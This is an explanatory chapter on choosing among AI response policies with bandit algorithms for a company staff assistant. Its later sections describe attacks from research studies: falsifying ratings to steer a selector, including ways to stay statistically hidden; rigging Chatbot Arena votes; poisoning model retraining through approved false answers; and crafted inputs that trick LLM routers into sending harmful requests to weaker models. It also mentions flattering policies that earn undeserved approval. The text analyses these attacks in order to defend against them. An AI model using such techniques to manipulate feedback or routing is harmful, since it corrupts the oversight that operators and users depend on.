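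CUPID may help most when people can't say what they want. In the quality ratings, its pick won 67% to 13% among 15 people with no stated goals, but lost 36% to 57% among 14 who received explicit requirements. These groups are too small to be sure of either result. Learning one person's taste is also risky, because some people like flattery.

### Does context pay?

For language models, the possible gain from context is large, but routers have achieved much less. In MixInstruct, no single model gives the best answer to more than about 21% of requests. Yet OrcaRouter gained less than 2 points over one good model, even with an offline start, and Wei and colleagues' quality gain on familiar tasks depended on one of those tasks. The best answer can also be only slightly better than the others, in which case choosing correctly hardly matters.

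*Learning to Optimize Feedback for One Million Students* (Schmucker et al., 2025) reports a similar result from a large tutoring deployment. A bandit learned which hint or other help to give after a wrong answer to each question, and this improved students' results. The paper also tested whether it helped to personalise the choice using features such as a student's estimated ability. Some hints did work better for some students, but the differences were often too small for a personalised choice to significantly outperform giving everyone the same good hint for a given question.

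The staff assistant has a better case than most for choosing a policy per request, because it only has to tell drafting requests from code requests, and using the wrong policy lowers the chance of success by 15 points for drafting and 25 for code. The sorting doesn't need to be very accurate. If the selector missorted a fifth of each type, the assistant would still succeed on 74.9% of requests. The selector would have to missort more than 41% of each before using Concise for everything became better.

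The company should therefore choose a policy by topic, and leave out departments, job grades and embeddings until it has evidence from a log with recorded propensities that they improve results. It can also avoid the four months of live trials by having both policies answer 135 past drafting requests and 55 past code requests. Carefully checking those 380 answers will probably be enough to tell which policy to use for each topic, before any employee has to work with a bad answer.

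## When conditions change or the candidates are still learning

UCB, Thompson sampling and LinUCB rely on each candidate's success rate staying the same. In a live deployment, a supplier can update a model without telling anyone, people can adjust to the policy they get, and a candidate can keep learning after launch.

### Forgetting old results

*Drift* is a change over time in how well the candidates do. Suppose Concise has succeeded on 71% of 2,000 rated uses when an update to its underlying model silently lowers its success rate to 51%. Detailed stays at 68%. After $n$ more uses, Concise's plain average is

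$$\frac{2{,}000\times 0.71 + 0.51\,n}{2{,}000+n}$$

which stays above 0.68 until $n$ reaches about 350. A selector that goes by this average loses 60 successes in that time, which is exactly the lead Concise had built up over Detailed before the update (2,000 × 0.03). With a record of 20,000 uses, the delay would be ten times as long. These are also rated uses. If employees rate 1% of answers, 350 ratings take 35,000 requests, or three and a half months at 10,000 requests a month, and the company loses about 6,000 successes.

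*Discounting* gives old results less weight. Each time a new result arrives, the selector multiplies the weight of every earlier one by a constant $\gamma$ just below 1. If $r_k$ is the result from $k$ uses ago, the estimate is

$$\hat\mu = \frac{\sum_k \gamma^k r_k}{\sum_k \gamma^k}$$

A *sliding window* averages only the last $W$ results and ignores the rest. The table compares these methods on the example.

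| Estimate of Concise | Uses before it falls to 0.68 | Value 200 uses after the update | Chance of being below 0.68 with no update |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain average | 353 | 0.69 | 0.2% |
| Discount of 0.997 | 54 | 0.62 | 4.4% |
| Discount of 0.99 | 16 | 0.54 | 17.5% |
| Window of 200 | 30 | 0.51 | 17.5% |

The last column shows the harm from forgetting when nothing has changed. With a discount of 0.99, the estimate is about as noisy as an average of 199 results, and it never gets more precise. Chance alone would put the estimate for Concise below Detailed's 0.68 on 17.5% of requests. Sending those requests to Detailed would lose about 53 successes in every 10,000 requests for as long as the selector runs, even with fresh ratings of Concise coming in throughout.

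Change detection avoids most of this loss by keeping the whole record until there is evidence against it. A simple version checks each block of 100 results and discards the old record if the block's success rate is too far below the earlier average. If the threshold is 57 successes or fewer, the check discards the record by mistake in about one block in 500. It detects the drop to 51% in the first full block about 90% of the time. A drop to 66%, just below Detailed, would take about 2,600 uses to detect, but the delay would lose only about 50 successes.

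Separate averages for drafting and code also keep a shift in the mix of requests from looking like a change in a policy's performance. If code grows from 30% to 40% of requests, Concise's overall success rate falls from 71% to 68% even though it is no worse at either topic.

The selector still has to explore, in case an unused candidate improves. Forgetting old feedback also makes the selector easier to mislead with a burst of falsified ratings, which can look just like drift.

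### Two routers designed for drift

Taberner-Miller (2026), in *ParetoBandit*, adds discounting to LinUCB. When a result for candidate $a$ arrives, the router first shrinks that candidate's stored evidence:

$$A_a \leftarrow \gamma^{\Delta} A_a + xx^\top, \qquad b_a \leftarrow \gamma^{\Delta} b_a + r\,x$$

Here $\Delta$ is the number of requests since the candidate's last update. With $\gamma = 0.997$, a result from 333 requests ago has 37% of its original weight, and one from 1,000 requests ago has 5%. The router also raises the uncertainty bonus of idle candidates by up to 14 times so that it eventually tries them again. A separate budget controller penalises expensive models whenever recent spending exceeds a ceiling.

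The tests replayed stored answers from three language models to 1,824 benchmark prompts. Conditions were normal for the first third, changed for the second and normal again for the last. In one test, Mistral-Large's score fell from about 0.92 to 0.75 while its price stayed the same. With a medium budget, the router cut Mistral's share of requests from 71% to 50%. This response was limited, because half of the requests still went to a model that cost more and scored lower on average than Llama, the cheapest model, which averaged 0.79. When Mistral's score returned to normal, its share rose only to 54%, and overall quality recovered to 97.5% of its original level.

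In the price test, Gemini-2.5-Pro became almost free and later returned to its normal price. The router raised quality by 0.071 under the tightest budget during the cheap period, and afterwards spent 1.04 times its ceiling. Without the budget controller, the same router spent 5.5 times the ceiling, while a LinUCB router with no forgetting and no controller spent 1.09 times. Discounting old data had left less evidence about expensive models, which raised their uncertainty bonus and led the router to try them more often. An operator who adds forgetting may therefore also need a spending limit.

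The router can also start using new models. It sent each new model 20 requests unconditionally, then let it compete with the others. It adopted a good, cheap model within about 142 requests in all 80 runs, and it rejected a bad model in every run.

These results come from a judge model that scored every answer immediately. The staff assistant would need a different discount, because this one applies per request, not per rating. If employees rate 1% of answers, a memory of 333 requests holds about three ratings. To hold 333 ratings, $\gamma$ would have to be about 0.99997. Taberner-Miller also observes that tuning for performance under stable conditions typically leads to no forgetting, so the operator has to include some changes in conditions in the tuning data.

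A second router, from Lee and Wong (2026), in *Drift-Aware LLM Routing with Sparse Contexts and Shared Budgets*, uses a sliding window. It learns from audits, in which it runs every model on a random share $\rho$ of requests and grades all the answers. Leaving out the terms for budgets and start-up, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound on its regret is

$$T\sqrt{\frac{s}{\rho W}} + W V_T$$

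where $s$ is the number of request features that matter and $V_T$ is the total amount of drift over $T$ requests. A longer window reduces the first term, which comes from sampling error. It increases the second, because each change distorts the estimates for about $W$ requests.

Lee and Wong simulated 4,800 requests with two abrupt changes. A router with a 700-request window and one that kept its full history both achieved 97.6% of the result of a router that always knew the true averages. A router that stopped learning after the first 400 requests achieved 96.9%. Continuing to learn helped a little, but forgetting made no measurable difference to the total, although the router with the window recovered faster after the second change. The audits also added substantial computation, because running all four models on 28% of requests generates about 0.84 extra answers per request.

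The company can often avoid this problem when it controls the updates itself. It knows when it updates each policy, so it can discard that policy's old ratings at that point and keep the ratings of the others.

### When people respond to the selector

A model update happens regardless of which policy the selector is using, but the choice of policy can change how people behave later. Suppose Detailed's explanations teach employees to write clearer requests, so that the next request after a Detailed answer is 8 percentage points more likely to succeed, whichever policy handles it. If used for every request, Detailed would succeed on 76% and Concise on 71%. But on any single request, Concise is 3 points more likely to succeed, so UCB or Thompson sampling would settle on Concise.

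Ordinary regret has the same blind spot. Let $r_t(a_1,\dots,a_t)$ be the average score on request $t$ after the choices $a_1$ to $a_t$. Ordinary regret replaces only the current choice and leaves the history as it was:

$$\max_a \sum_{t=1}^{T}\bigl[r_t(a_1,\dots,a_{t-1},a) - r_t(a_1,\dots,a_t)\bigr]$$

In 2012, Arora, Dekel and Tewari proposed *policy regret*, which compares the selector with what would have happened if it had used one candidate from the start:

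$$\max_a \sum_{t=1}^{T}\bigl[r_t(a,\dots,a) - r_t(a_1,\dots,a_t)\bigr]$$

Over 1,000 requests, a selector that always uses Concise has an ordinary regret of zero and a policy regret of about 50 successes. One that always uses Detailed has an ordinary regret of 30 and a policy regret of zero. Ranking the two by ordinary regret would therefore put the Concise selector first, even though the Detailed selector produces about 50 more successes.

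The selector can learn about such effects by using one policy for many requests in a row. In a block of 50, Detailed would average about 76% even if Concise came just before it, while Concise would average about 71%. Arora and colleagues showed that working in blocks can make policy regret grow more slowly than the number of requests if people's reactions depend only on a limited number of recent choices. If reactions can depend on the entire history, no algorithm can guarantee this, because one early choice might put people off permanently.

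The more complete approach is to treat the choice as a reinforcement learning problem and model how each decision changes later situations. Abbasi-Yadkori, Pacchiano and Phan (2020), in *Regret Balancing for Bandit and RL Model Selection*, point out that many recommendation systems use bandit algorithms even though their decisions can change future traffic. They add that a simpler bandit method may still be preferable when there isn't enough data to solve the full problem.

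### The cost of switching

Switching policies can itself cause failures, since an employee who is used to short answers may misread a long one. Suppose each switch lowers the chance of success on the next request by 10 percentage points. If Thompson sampling chose a policy for each of one employee's requests with the probabilities from the earlier example (51%, 30% and 19%), consecutive requests would go to different policies 61% of the time. Switching would then lose about 6 successes per 100 requests, twice the 3 lost to exploration itself. Choosing a policy once every 20 requests would reduce the loss from switching to about 0.3 successes per 100 requests.

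Longer blocks mean fewer switches but slower learning. With $T/B$ blocks of $B$ requests, EXP3's regret bound grows in proportion to $\sqrt{TB}$, and there are at most $T/B$ switches. The sum of the regret bound and the number of switches is smallest when $B$ is about $T^{1/3}$, and it is then of order $T^{2/3}$. Dekel, Ding, Koren and Peres proved in 2014 that no algorithm can do substantially better in the worst case. For 10,000 requests, $T^{2/3}$ is about 464, compared with 100 for $\sqrt{T}$.

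In that worst case, the scores vary over time in a way that hides which policy is best. If the average scores are stable, the company can try each policy 290 times in a row and then commit to one, which takes at most three switches.

### Choosing a model against an adaptive opponent

The opponent may also be a selector learning from the same interaction. Mammadli, Woisetschläger and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions* with ten open-weight language models and five classic games. In each round, a selector picks a model to play against an unknown opponent. The choice matters because the models play very differently. In Chicken, where both sides do badly if neither gives way, one Granite model did not give way in 96% of rounds, while two other Granite models always gave way.

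When each opponent was a single fixed model, Thompson sampling did better in every game than the other selectors, including those based on text embeddings or on a language model's own reflection. But even in Cournot Duopoly, its strongest game, it did worse than the best fixed model.

In Cournot Duopoly, two firms decide how much to produce, and the price falls as total production rises. The researchers also used this game to test selectors against each other. The score gives equal weight to the result of the game and to how cheap the model is.

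| Selector | Score (out of 100) |
| --- | --- |
| Thompson sampling | 72.4 |
| Thompson sampling with a sliding window | 65.9 |
| Thompson sampling with discounting | 63.1 |
| EXP3 | 60.2 |

The three methods designed for changing conditions all did worse than the one that assumes fixed averages. One plausible reason is that each run lasted only 300 rounds. That is 30 rounds per model if ten models share them equally, so a selector that gives older results less weight may lose evidence before it has learned much.

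The result is weak evidence against forgetting in general. It covers one game, and the researchers ran each pairing of selectors only once, although they found that comparisons between fixed models needed about 150 repetitions before the number of detectable differences levelled off. The models also received only the current round as input, so they couldn't retaliate for an earlier betrayal. An opponent could adapt only by changing which model it used.

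### Why a candidate that learns can look bad

So far each candidate has been a finished policy, but now suppose Detailed keeps learning from its own results. Its success rate starts at 60%, rises steadily to 80% over its first 1,000 uses and then stays there. Concise remains at 71%. If the company tries each policy 290 times and commits to the one that did better, Detailed will average about 63% in the trial and the company will almost certainly drop it. Yet over 10,000 requests, Detailed alone would produce 7,900 successes, compared with 7,100 for Concise alone.

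Agarwal, Luo and colleagues (2016), in *Corralling a Band of Bandit Algorithms*, explain why an ordinary bandit algorithm doesn't solve the problem of choosing among candidates that are still learning. Its guarantee compares the selector with how each candidate did during the run. But a candidate can do badly partly because the selector rarely used it, which left it little feedback to learn from. The right comparison is with how well the candidate would have done on its own, with feedback on every request.

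They also prove that no selector can guarantee this without further assumptions. For some pairs of learners, one would do almost perfectly alone, yet any selector that combines the two has regret proportional to the number of requests. A learner in such a pair can behave completely differently once it misses some feedback. Agarwal and colleagues rule this out with a *stability* condition. If the selector uses a learner with probability $p$ and divides its losses by $p$, as in EXP3, the learner's regret may grow by at most a factor of $(1/p)^\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is at most 1. For a learner that gets one request in twenty and has $\alpha = 1/2$, the factor is about 4.5.

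### CORRAL

Their algorithm, CORRAL, then works as follows.

1. Give each of the $M$ candidates a probability of $1/M$ and the same learning rate $\eta$.
2. Draw a candidate from these probabilities, use it and observe its loss $L$.
3. Send $L/p_i$ to the chosen candidate $i$ as feedback, and zero to the others.
4. Update every candidate's probability by the rule below, then mix in a tiny equal share for each.
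5. If a candidate's probability falls below a threshold, raise its learning rate slightly and set a new threshold at half its current probability.

The update is

$$\frac{1}{p_i} \leftarrow \frac{1}{p_i} + \eta_i(\ell_i - \lambda)$$

where $\ell_i$ is the feedback from step 3 and $\lambda$ is the number that makes the new probabilities add up to 1. In the EXP3 example with $\eta = 0.1$, one failure reduced a candidate's probability from 2% to about 1 in 7,300. Under CORRAL's rule, the same failure reduces it to about 1.8%. A slow starter therefore keeps getting some feedback, and the higher learning rate in step 5 lets it regain requests quickly if it starts to do well.

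If candidate $i$ has regret of at most $R_i(T)$ when it runs alone, and $\alpha = 1$, CORRAL's regret is at most of order

$$\sqrt{MT} + M R_i(T)$$

ignoring logarithms. To get this guarantee, the operator has to know $T$ and $R_i(T)$ in advance, because $\eta$ depends on both. With several promising candidates, the operator can use the largest of their bounds, but then the guarantee is only as good as the bound for the slowest learner. *Corralling Stochastic Bandit Algorithms* (2020) develops a version for actions with fixed average scores.

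CORRAL can also combine several copies of one learner that start from different assumptions. Agarwal and colleagues give the example of Thompson sampling with a different prior in each copy, which would protect the company if one prior were badly wrong.

### Regret balancing

Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues propose a simpler method that needs no stability condition. It estimates how much regret each candidate has caused so far and always uses the one with the smallest estimate. A candidate's total can be small because it does well or because the selector has hardly used it, so the rule both exploits good candidates and explores little-used ones.

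Let $N_i$ be the number of times the selector has used candidate $i$, $S_i$ its total score, and $U(n)$ an upper bound on the best candidate's regret after $n$ uses. The selector first computes an optimistic value for the best achievable average, then each candidate's estimated regret:

$$b = \max_i \frac{S_i + U(N_i)}{N_i}, \qquad \hat G_i = N_i\, b - S_i$$

The table applies this to the same 100 ratings as the UCB example. The three policies are fixed again, so $U$ only has to allow for chance, and $U(n) = \sqrt{n}$ is roughly enough.

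| Policy | Uses | Successes | Optimistic average | Estimated regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Concise | 60 | 42 | 0.83 | 13.0 |
| Detailed | 30 | 20 | 0.85 | 7.5 |
| Friendly | 10 | 6 | **0.92** | **3.2** |

Friendly gets the next request. If it keeps succeeding 60% of the time, it gets about 12 requests in a row before Detailed's estimated regret is smaller.

As long as $U$ covers the best candidate, $b$ is at least the true best average, so no candidate's regret can be much larger than $U$. The total regret over all $M$ candidates is then at most $M$ times the largest value of $U$. But the proof requires the best achievable average to stay constant, so it fails under drift. CORRAL can tolerate changing conditions if its candidates can.

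The guarantee can also be too weak to help in a short deployment. For the version of Detailed that rises from 60% to 80%, $U(n) = 5\sqrt{n}$ covers the loss while Detailed is learning and leaves room for random variation. With Concise as the only other candidate, the method guarantees a regret of at most 1,000 over 10,000 requests, measured against the 80% that Detailed reaches. Using Concise throughout would give a regret of only 900. Over 100,000 requests, the bound is about 3,200, compared with 9,000 for Concise.

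Choosing $U$ is harder. If it is too small, the selector can give a slow learner too few requests, and if it is too large, the selector explores too much. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues show that, in general, a near-optimal selector needs either a suitable $U$ or a way to test the underlying actions directly. *Regret Bound Balancing and Elimination for Model Selection in Bandits and RL* (Pacchiano, Dann and colleagues, 2020) gives each candidate its own proposed bound, which may be wrong, and drops any candidate that violates its bound. With bounds of $2\sqrt{n}$ and $6\sqrt{n}$, balancing gives the first candidate nine times as many requests as the second. Someone still has to propose the bounds, and theoretical ones are usually much too loose.

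### Learning the bounds from the data

*Data-Driven Online Model Selection With Regret Guarantees* (Pacchiano, Dann and Gentile, 2024) removes the need to propose bounds. The first algorithm gives each candidate a coefficient $d_i$, which usually starts at 1, and always uses the candidate with the smallest $d_i\sqrt{n_i}$, where $n_i$ is the number of times that candidate has been used. After each result, it doubles $d_i$ if the candidate's average is further below the best average than $d_i$ and chance can explain. Because the algorithm keeps $d_i\sqrt{n_i}$ roughly equal across candidates, each doubling eventually cuts that candidate's number of uses to about a quarter of what it would have been, but never removes the candidate. A second algorithm estimates $d_i$ directly from the difference in averages, so the coefficient can also fall when a candidate improves.

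If $d$ is the smallest coefficient that any candidate actually needs, the regret is at most of order

$$dM\sqrt{T} + d^2\sqrt{MT}$$

ignoring logarithms. The second term is the price of not knowing $d$, and earlier work showed that some dependence on $d^2$ is generally unavoidable. For the learning version of Detailed, $d$ is about 3.4, so the guarantee is weaker than the one with a known bound. Its advantage is that the operator doesn't need to supply that bound.

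In five of six simulated tests, one of the two new algorithms had the lowest regret. In the sixth, plain UCB did better, with a regret of 918 against 1,413. CORRAL's regret was at least about twice that of the better new algorithm in every test. One test used several copies of the same unreliable learner, and the new algorithms had much lower regret than a single copy. Some copies were lucky early on and settled on a good action, and the selector could move requests to them. However, all six tests had stable conditions, which the theory also assumes.

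A better solution for the staff assistant is to give every candidate enough training data. When an employee corrects a draft, the company can use the corrected version to train all three policies, whichever one wrote the original. It can keep the policies fixed between releases and enter each retrained version as a new candidate, with a weak prior based on the old version's record. The company still has to test each new version, but the selector no longer has to estimate how good a candidate might become.

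## How outsiders can steer the choice with false feedback

A selector acts on whatever feedback it receives, including any *false feedback*, which somebody alters or invents to influence the selector. For example, an employee who wants the company to switch to Detailed might give Concise a thumbs-down even though its code was fine. The same thumbs-down would be honest if the employee gave it because the code didn't run.

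### Who might do it

The people who could falsify feedback differ a lot in what they can see and change.

| Who | What they see | What they can change | What they may want |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One employee | Answers to their own requests | Their own ratings | Their favourite policy as the default |
| A coordinated group, such as a department | Answers to all its members | All its members' ratings | A policy that suits the group's work |
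| A rival supplier | Its own model, and answers to any accounts it controls | Ratings from those accounts | More use of its model |
| Someone with access to the records | Every choice and every rating | Any rating, before the selector uses it | Any of these, or plain sabotage |

When honest ratings are scarce, one employee may be able to change which policy is chosen. Suppose the company splits its 1,200 ratings a year evenly between Concise and Detailed, and the honest ratings match the true success rates. Concise then has 426 positive ratings out of 600, or 71%, compared with 68% for Detailed. An employee could bring Concise's average below Detailed's by adding 27 false thumbs-down over the year, or about one every two weeks.

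Choosing a policy separately for each topic makes manipulation harder, because the gaps between the policies' ratings are wider. If 70% of the same ratings were for drafting and 30% for code, it would take about 97 false thumbs-down to push Concise below Detailed on drafting, or about 90 to push Detailed below Concise on code. A group could still do this easily, since twenty people who each left one false rating a week would add 1,040 a year, almost as many as the whole company's honest ratings.

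### Why so little falsification is needed

Jun, Ma and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits*, study the most powerful attacker in the table. This attacker sits between the users and the selector, sees which candidate the selector used and the true result, and can change the result before the selector receives it. The attacker tries to make the selector use an inferior candidate, the target, almost every time. The paper measures the size of the attack as the total amount by which the attacker changes the results.

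They prove that the total falsification needed grows only with $\log T$ for two common algorithms, UCB and ε-greedy. The latter normally uses the candidate with the best average but sometimes picks one at random, less and less often over time. The attacker leaves the target's results alone and makes every other candidate look worse than the target. An efficient selector soon abandons candidates that look worse, so the attacker has to falsify results only on the rare occasions when the selector tries one of them again.

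Suppose the attacker wants Detailed to win over a million rated requests. The attacker turns some of the other two policies' successes into failures, at random, so that each appears to succeed 48% of the time. Detailed's honest 68% is now the best average by 0.20, and the UCB bound given earlier limits how often the selector uses each of the others:

$$n(a) \le \frac{8\ln T}{\Delta(a)^2} = \frac{8\times 13.8}{0.20^2} \approx 2{,}763$$

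The attacker has to lower Concise's measured success rate by 23 points and Friendly's by 12. The expected number of flipped ratings is at most 2,763 × (0.23 + 0.12), or about 970. Flipping these ratings, fewer than one in a thousand, gives Detailed over 99% of requests and loses the company about 30,000 successes compared with using Concise throughout. Making Friendly win by the same margin would take at most about 1,630 flips and lose the company about 110,000 successes.

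The same calculation gives about 645 flips over 10,000 requests, so the attacker needs only about half as many again for a run a hundred times as long. The bound is also loose. If each average stayed at its apparent value, UCB1 would use Concise and Friendly only about 660 times each in a million requests, and the attacker would need about 230 flips. By the end, the selector would try Concise and Friendly only about once each in 20,000 rated requests, so it would get very little evidence that could correct the mistake.

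Falsely praising the target requires changing many more ratings than falsely criticizing its rivals. The attacker would have to flip about 229,000 ratings to create the same lead of 0.20 by raising Detailed's apparent success rate to 91%, because the selector would use Detailed almost every time and nearly a quarter of its results would need changing. Jun and colleagues point out that the total change needed to push the target up grows in proportion to $T$. A supplier with access to the records would therefore do better to lower its rivals' ratings than to raise its own model's.

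The worked example assumes that the attacker knows the true success rates, but Jun and colleagues show that an attacker can instead estimate them from the results so far and add a safety margin. The total change the attacker makes to the feedback still grows only with $\log T$, apart from much slower-growing factors. In a simulation with two candidates, their attack made ε-greedy use the worse one in 9,994 of 10,000 rounds, up from 6 without the attack. UCB used the worse one in all but 2 of 10 million rounds, up from 156 rounds without the attack.

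But this version assumes that the attacker can lower a result by any amount. In the UCB simulations, a large reduction near the beginning made up much of the attacker's total changes to the results, and it lowered the better candidate's average for a long time. An attacker can't make a reduction that large with a single thumbs-down. Jun and colleagues say that bounded or discrete results need a new analysis.

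### Attacks on any no-regret algorithm

The attack in *Adversarial Attacks on Adversarial Bandits* (Ma and Zhou, 2023) keeps every falsified result between 0 and 1. It works on any *no-regret* algorithm, meaning one whose regret over $T$ rounds grows at most in proportion to $T^\alpha$ for some $\alpha$ below 1. The attacker doesn't need to know which algorithm the selector uses, only its $\alpha$, which is 1/2 for EXP3.

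Whenever the selector uses a candidate other than the target, the attacker reports the worst possible result. The selector then receives the same feedback as if the target were the best candidate, so its regret guarantee ensures that it rarely uses anything else. If the target's honest results always stay clearly above the worst possible, the attacker's total change to the feedback is at most of order $T^\alpha$. If they don't, the attacker also has to improve the target's reported results slightly, and the bound rises to order $T^{(1+\alpha)/2}$. Both bounds grow faster than $\log T$ but become negligible relative to $T$ as $T$ increases.

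In a simulation with two candidates, EXP3 normally chose the worse one in 1.5% of a million rounds. When an attacker falsified results to promote that candidate, EXP3 chose it in 98.5% of rounds, and the attacker changed the results by an average of about 0.01 per round. The attack was less efficient over 1,000 rounds, where EXP3 chose the target 81.5% of the time and the average change was 0.19 per round. Against a version of EXP3 built to tolerate some falsification, the attacker still got the target chosen in 63% to 98% of a million rounds, depending on how much falsification the algorithm allowed for.

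Ma and Zhou note that their attack requires less tampering with the feedback as the selector's regret guarantee improves. They also explain why a selector can have low regret even while someone is steering it. Suppose two products attract equally many clicks, and the seller of one wants a recommender always to show it. The recommender loses no clicks by doing so, so its regret stays at zero even though the seller gets what he wanted.

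### When the attack has to stay hidden

The attacks that need the fewest flips are also the easiest to notice. In the running example, an attacker who turned every success of Concise and Friendly into a failure would need at most about 310 flips, a third of the earlier number, because UCB would abandon them sooner. But Concise would then fail dozens of times in a row, which should make any operator suspicious.

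*Stealthy Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits* (Wang, Wang and Wang, 2024) studies what an attacker can do without triggering a statistical test. After each result for a candidate, the test computes a confidence interval around that candidate's average so far. If the candidate's results all come from the same distribution, every interval should contain its true average, so the test reports an attack when no single value lies in all the intervals. In simulations with 10 and 30 candidates, the test usually detected Jun and colleagues' attack on UCB.

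For UCB1 and ε-greedy, whether a hidden attack can succeed depends on the first result. If that result exceeds the target's true average by more than the margin of error after one result, an attack that passes the test will almost certainly fail, because either the selector seldom uses the target or the total change to the feedback grows in proportion to $T$. If the first result is lower than that, Wang and colleagues give an attack that passes the test and succeeds with high probability, with a total change that grows with $\log T$. They also construct other learning algorithms on which a hidden attack succeeds almost every time.

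This gives the staff assistant little protection. With three policies and a 5% chance of a false alarm, the margin of error after one thumbs-up or thumbs-down is about 1.6, but a rating can exceed Detailed's average by at most 0.32. The first rating therefore never rules out a hidden attack.

The test also detects only changes in the ratings. If the attacker falsifies Concise's ratings at a steady rate from the start, the ratings look the same as those of a policy that really succeeds 48% of the time. If the attack begins after 2,000 honest ratings, the test would raise the alarm only when Concise's average had dropped to about 57%. Detailed would already have taken the lead when that average fell to 68%. To catch a small shift like this, the company would need evidence from outside the ratings, such as a trusted check of some answers.

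### Votes on a public ranking

Two studies from January 2025 show how many false votes it might take to change the ranking on Chatbot Arena, a public website. Visitors enter a request, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Like a selector, the site turns strangers' reactions into scores, but it only ranks models and doesn't decide which one people use. Both studies added false votes to a copy of about 1.7 million past votes and did not change the real ranking.

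*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) shows that hiding the models' names offers little protection. A simple classifier based on word counts could distinguish a target model's answers from other models' with more than 95% accuracy for most models. In a simulation, the attacker voted for or against the target whenever the classifier recognised it. Moving one of the top five models by one place took between 163 and 3,125 votes, and lifting the fifth to first took 3,127. Low-ranked models, which had fewer honest votes, were easier to move. The lowest-ranked one rose four places with 381 votes.

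The attacker needed about 206,000 requests to cast those 3,127 votes, because the site picks models at random and the target seldom appears. Someone attacking a selector with three policies would get responses from the target much more often, and might not need a classifier if the assistant shows which policy answered.

*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) shows that false votes on other models can also change a target model's rank. Chatbot Arena fits Bradley-Terry scores to all the votes together, so a vote between two models also affects the estimates for models they have faced. With 20,000 false votes and perfect knowledge of which model wrote each answer, an attacker who voted only on the target raised it by about 4 places, while one who also voted on other models raised it by about 10. Even when the target never appeared, false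 votes on other models raised it by 5 or 6 places.

According to the abstract, hundreds of votes can improve a ranking, but these main results use 20,000. In a more realistic simulation, with 25 models and a classifier that sometimes misidentified them, the attacker who used every vote gained about 3 or 5 places on average, depending on the method. Min and colleagues also tried discarding votes that contradicted a clear favourite. Their strictest filter reduced the gain in the main test from about 10 places to about 6.

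This spillover doesn't affect a selector that keeps a separate average for each policy, since a false rating of Friendly changes only Friendly's average. LinUCB pools ratings across departments, so one department's false ratings can change which policy the others get.

The effect of false feedback may also last longer in a selector than in a ranking. Chatbot Arena can keep collecting honest votes on a model that false votes have pushed down, but a selector may almost stop using a policy that has received false negative feedback, and would then collect little honest feedback to correct the error.

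### False ratings in training data

False ratings can do more damage if the company also uses them to retrain a policy. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested this on small open language models in *LLM Hypnosis*. They simulated a user who sometimes gets the model to produce a false statement and then approves it. They then retrained the model on 2,000 rated answers, 10% of them from this user.

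Before retraining, the model chose a false claim about an invented animal in 5% of multiple-choice questions. After retraining, it chose the false claim in 51% or 65% of them, depending on how the simulated user worded the requests. Its score on a general knowledge test hardly changed, so a routine check of its abilities would not have revealed the problem.

The effect was much weaker when the model answered in its own words. At this scale, its answers about the animal reverted to what they had been before the retraining, and the same mostly happened with false financial news. Even when half of 10,000 training examples were poisoned, only 16% of its open answers contained the false content. Insecure code was the exception, with the retrained model writing a known security flaw into 60% of its solutions. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to reinforce something a model can already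 do than to override its existing knowledge. A second training method produced far lower figures, 11% in multiple choice and 5% in open answers, although they call the results comparable.

In these experiments, honest feedback did little to dilute the false ratings. With 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 honest ones, the model still chose false financial news in 73% of multiple-choice questions, up from 34% before poisoning. An average is much more robust, since flipping 100 of 10,000 ratings for Concise would lower its average by one percentage point.

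A selector with fixed policies also can't learn a new security flaw from false ratings. The company loses this protection if it trains the policies on the same ratings.

### Inputs that mislead a router

An attacker can also steer the choice by wording a request so that the router misjudges it. Checking ratings for fraud won't stop this, because the attack doesn't use feedback. It affects only that request, provided the router doesn't learn from the result, whereas false feedback changes what the selector has learned and can affect everyone's later requests.

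In *RerouteGuard*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured this on four routers that choose between a strong, expensive model and a weak, cheap one. They set each router to send half of the normal requests to each model, then added crafted text to the requests. The table gives the share of requests that moved to the attacker's chosen model, out of those that would otherwise have gone to the other one. Each range covers the four routers.

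| Attacker's aim | Attacker sees the router's scores | Attacker doesn't see them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Raise costs by sending maths problems to the strong model | 86–99% | 41–90% |
| Lower quality by sending maths problems to the weak model | 10–95% | 18–77% |
| Get harmful requests answered by the weak model | 9–92% | 10–63% |

The last column probably overstates what a complete outsider could do, because the researchers built the added text from example requests they had selected using the same four routers. The first two aims also require an attacker who can intercept and alter other people's requests, but an ordinary user can carry out the third. On the most vulnerable router, the share of harmful requests that got a harmful answer rose from 43% to 73%. On another, the attack that used the router's scores had almost no effect.

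Misleading inputs are a minor risk for the staff assistant. An employee could disguise a drafting request as code to get Detailed, but the answer would be 15 percentage points less likely to succeed. The risk is serious when one candidate is less safe than the others or costs much more.

Zhang and colleagues also cite a news report of misleading inputs working on a live system. Adding a short phrase to a harmful request reportedly made the router in OpenAI's GPT-5 send it to a weaker model, which answered it. The evidence on false feedback is less direct, because none of the studies documents an attack on a live selector. The three bandit studies used simulated results, the two ranking studies replayed old votes, and Hillel and colleagues retrained models in a laboratory.

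In a note in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, Chatbot Arena says it knew of no attempts to manipulate its ranking. Such attempts could be hard to recognise, though. If a few employees falsely rated Concise down, the company's log would show only that Concise had become a little less popular.

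## How a policy can win approval it does not deserve

A selector can choose the wrong policy even when nobody has falsified a rating. One candidate may have had a lucky run. Another may have a habit that people like, such as flattery, which earns approval for answers that fail. A third may do well during its trial and worse afterwards. More ratings correct for luck, but they only strengthen the evidence that people like the flattering policy, and ratings from a trial cannot reveal a change that comes after it.

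### The lucky winner

Suppose a company scores ten equally good policies, each with a standard error of 0.03, which takes about 230 ratings per policy. The highest of ten independent normal draws lies on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner's score overstates its quality by

$$1.54 \times 0.03 \approx 0.046$$

This is the *winner's curse*. With a hundred candidates, the overstatement grows to about 0.075, and with four times as many ratings it halves.

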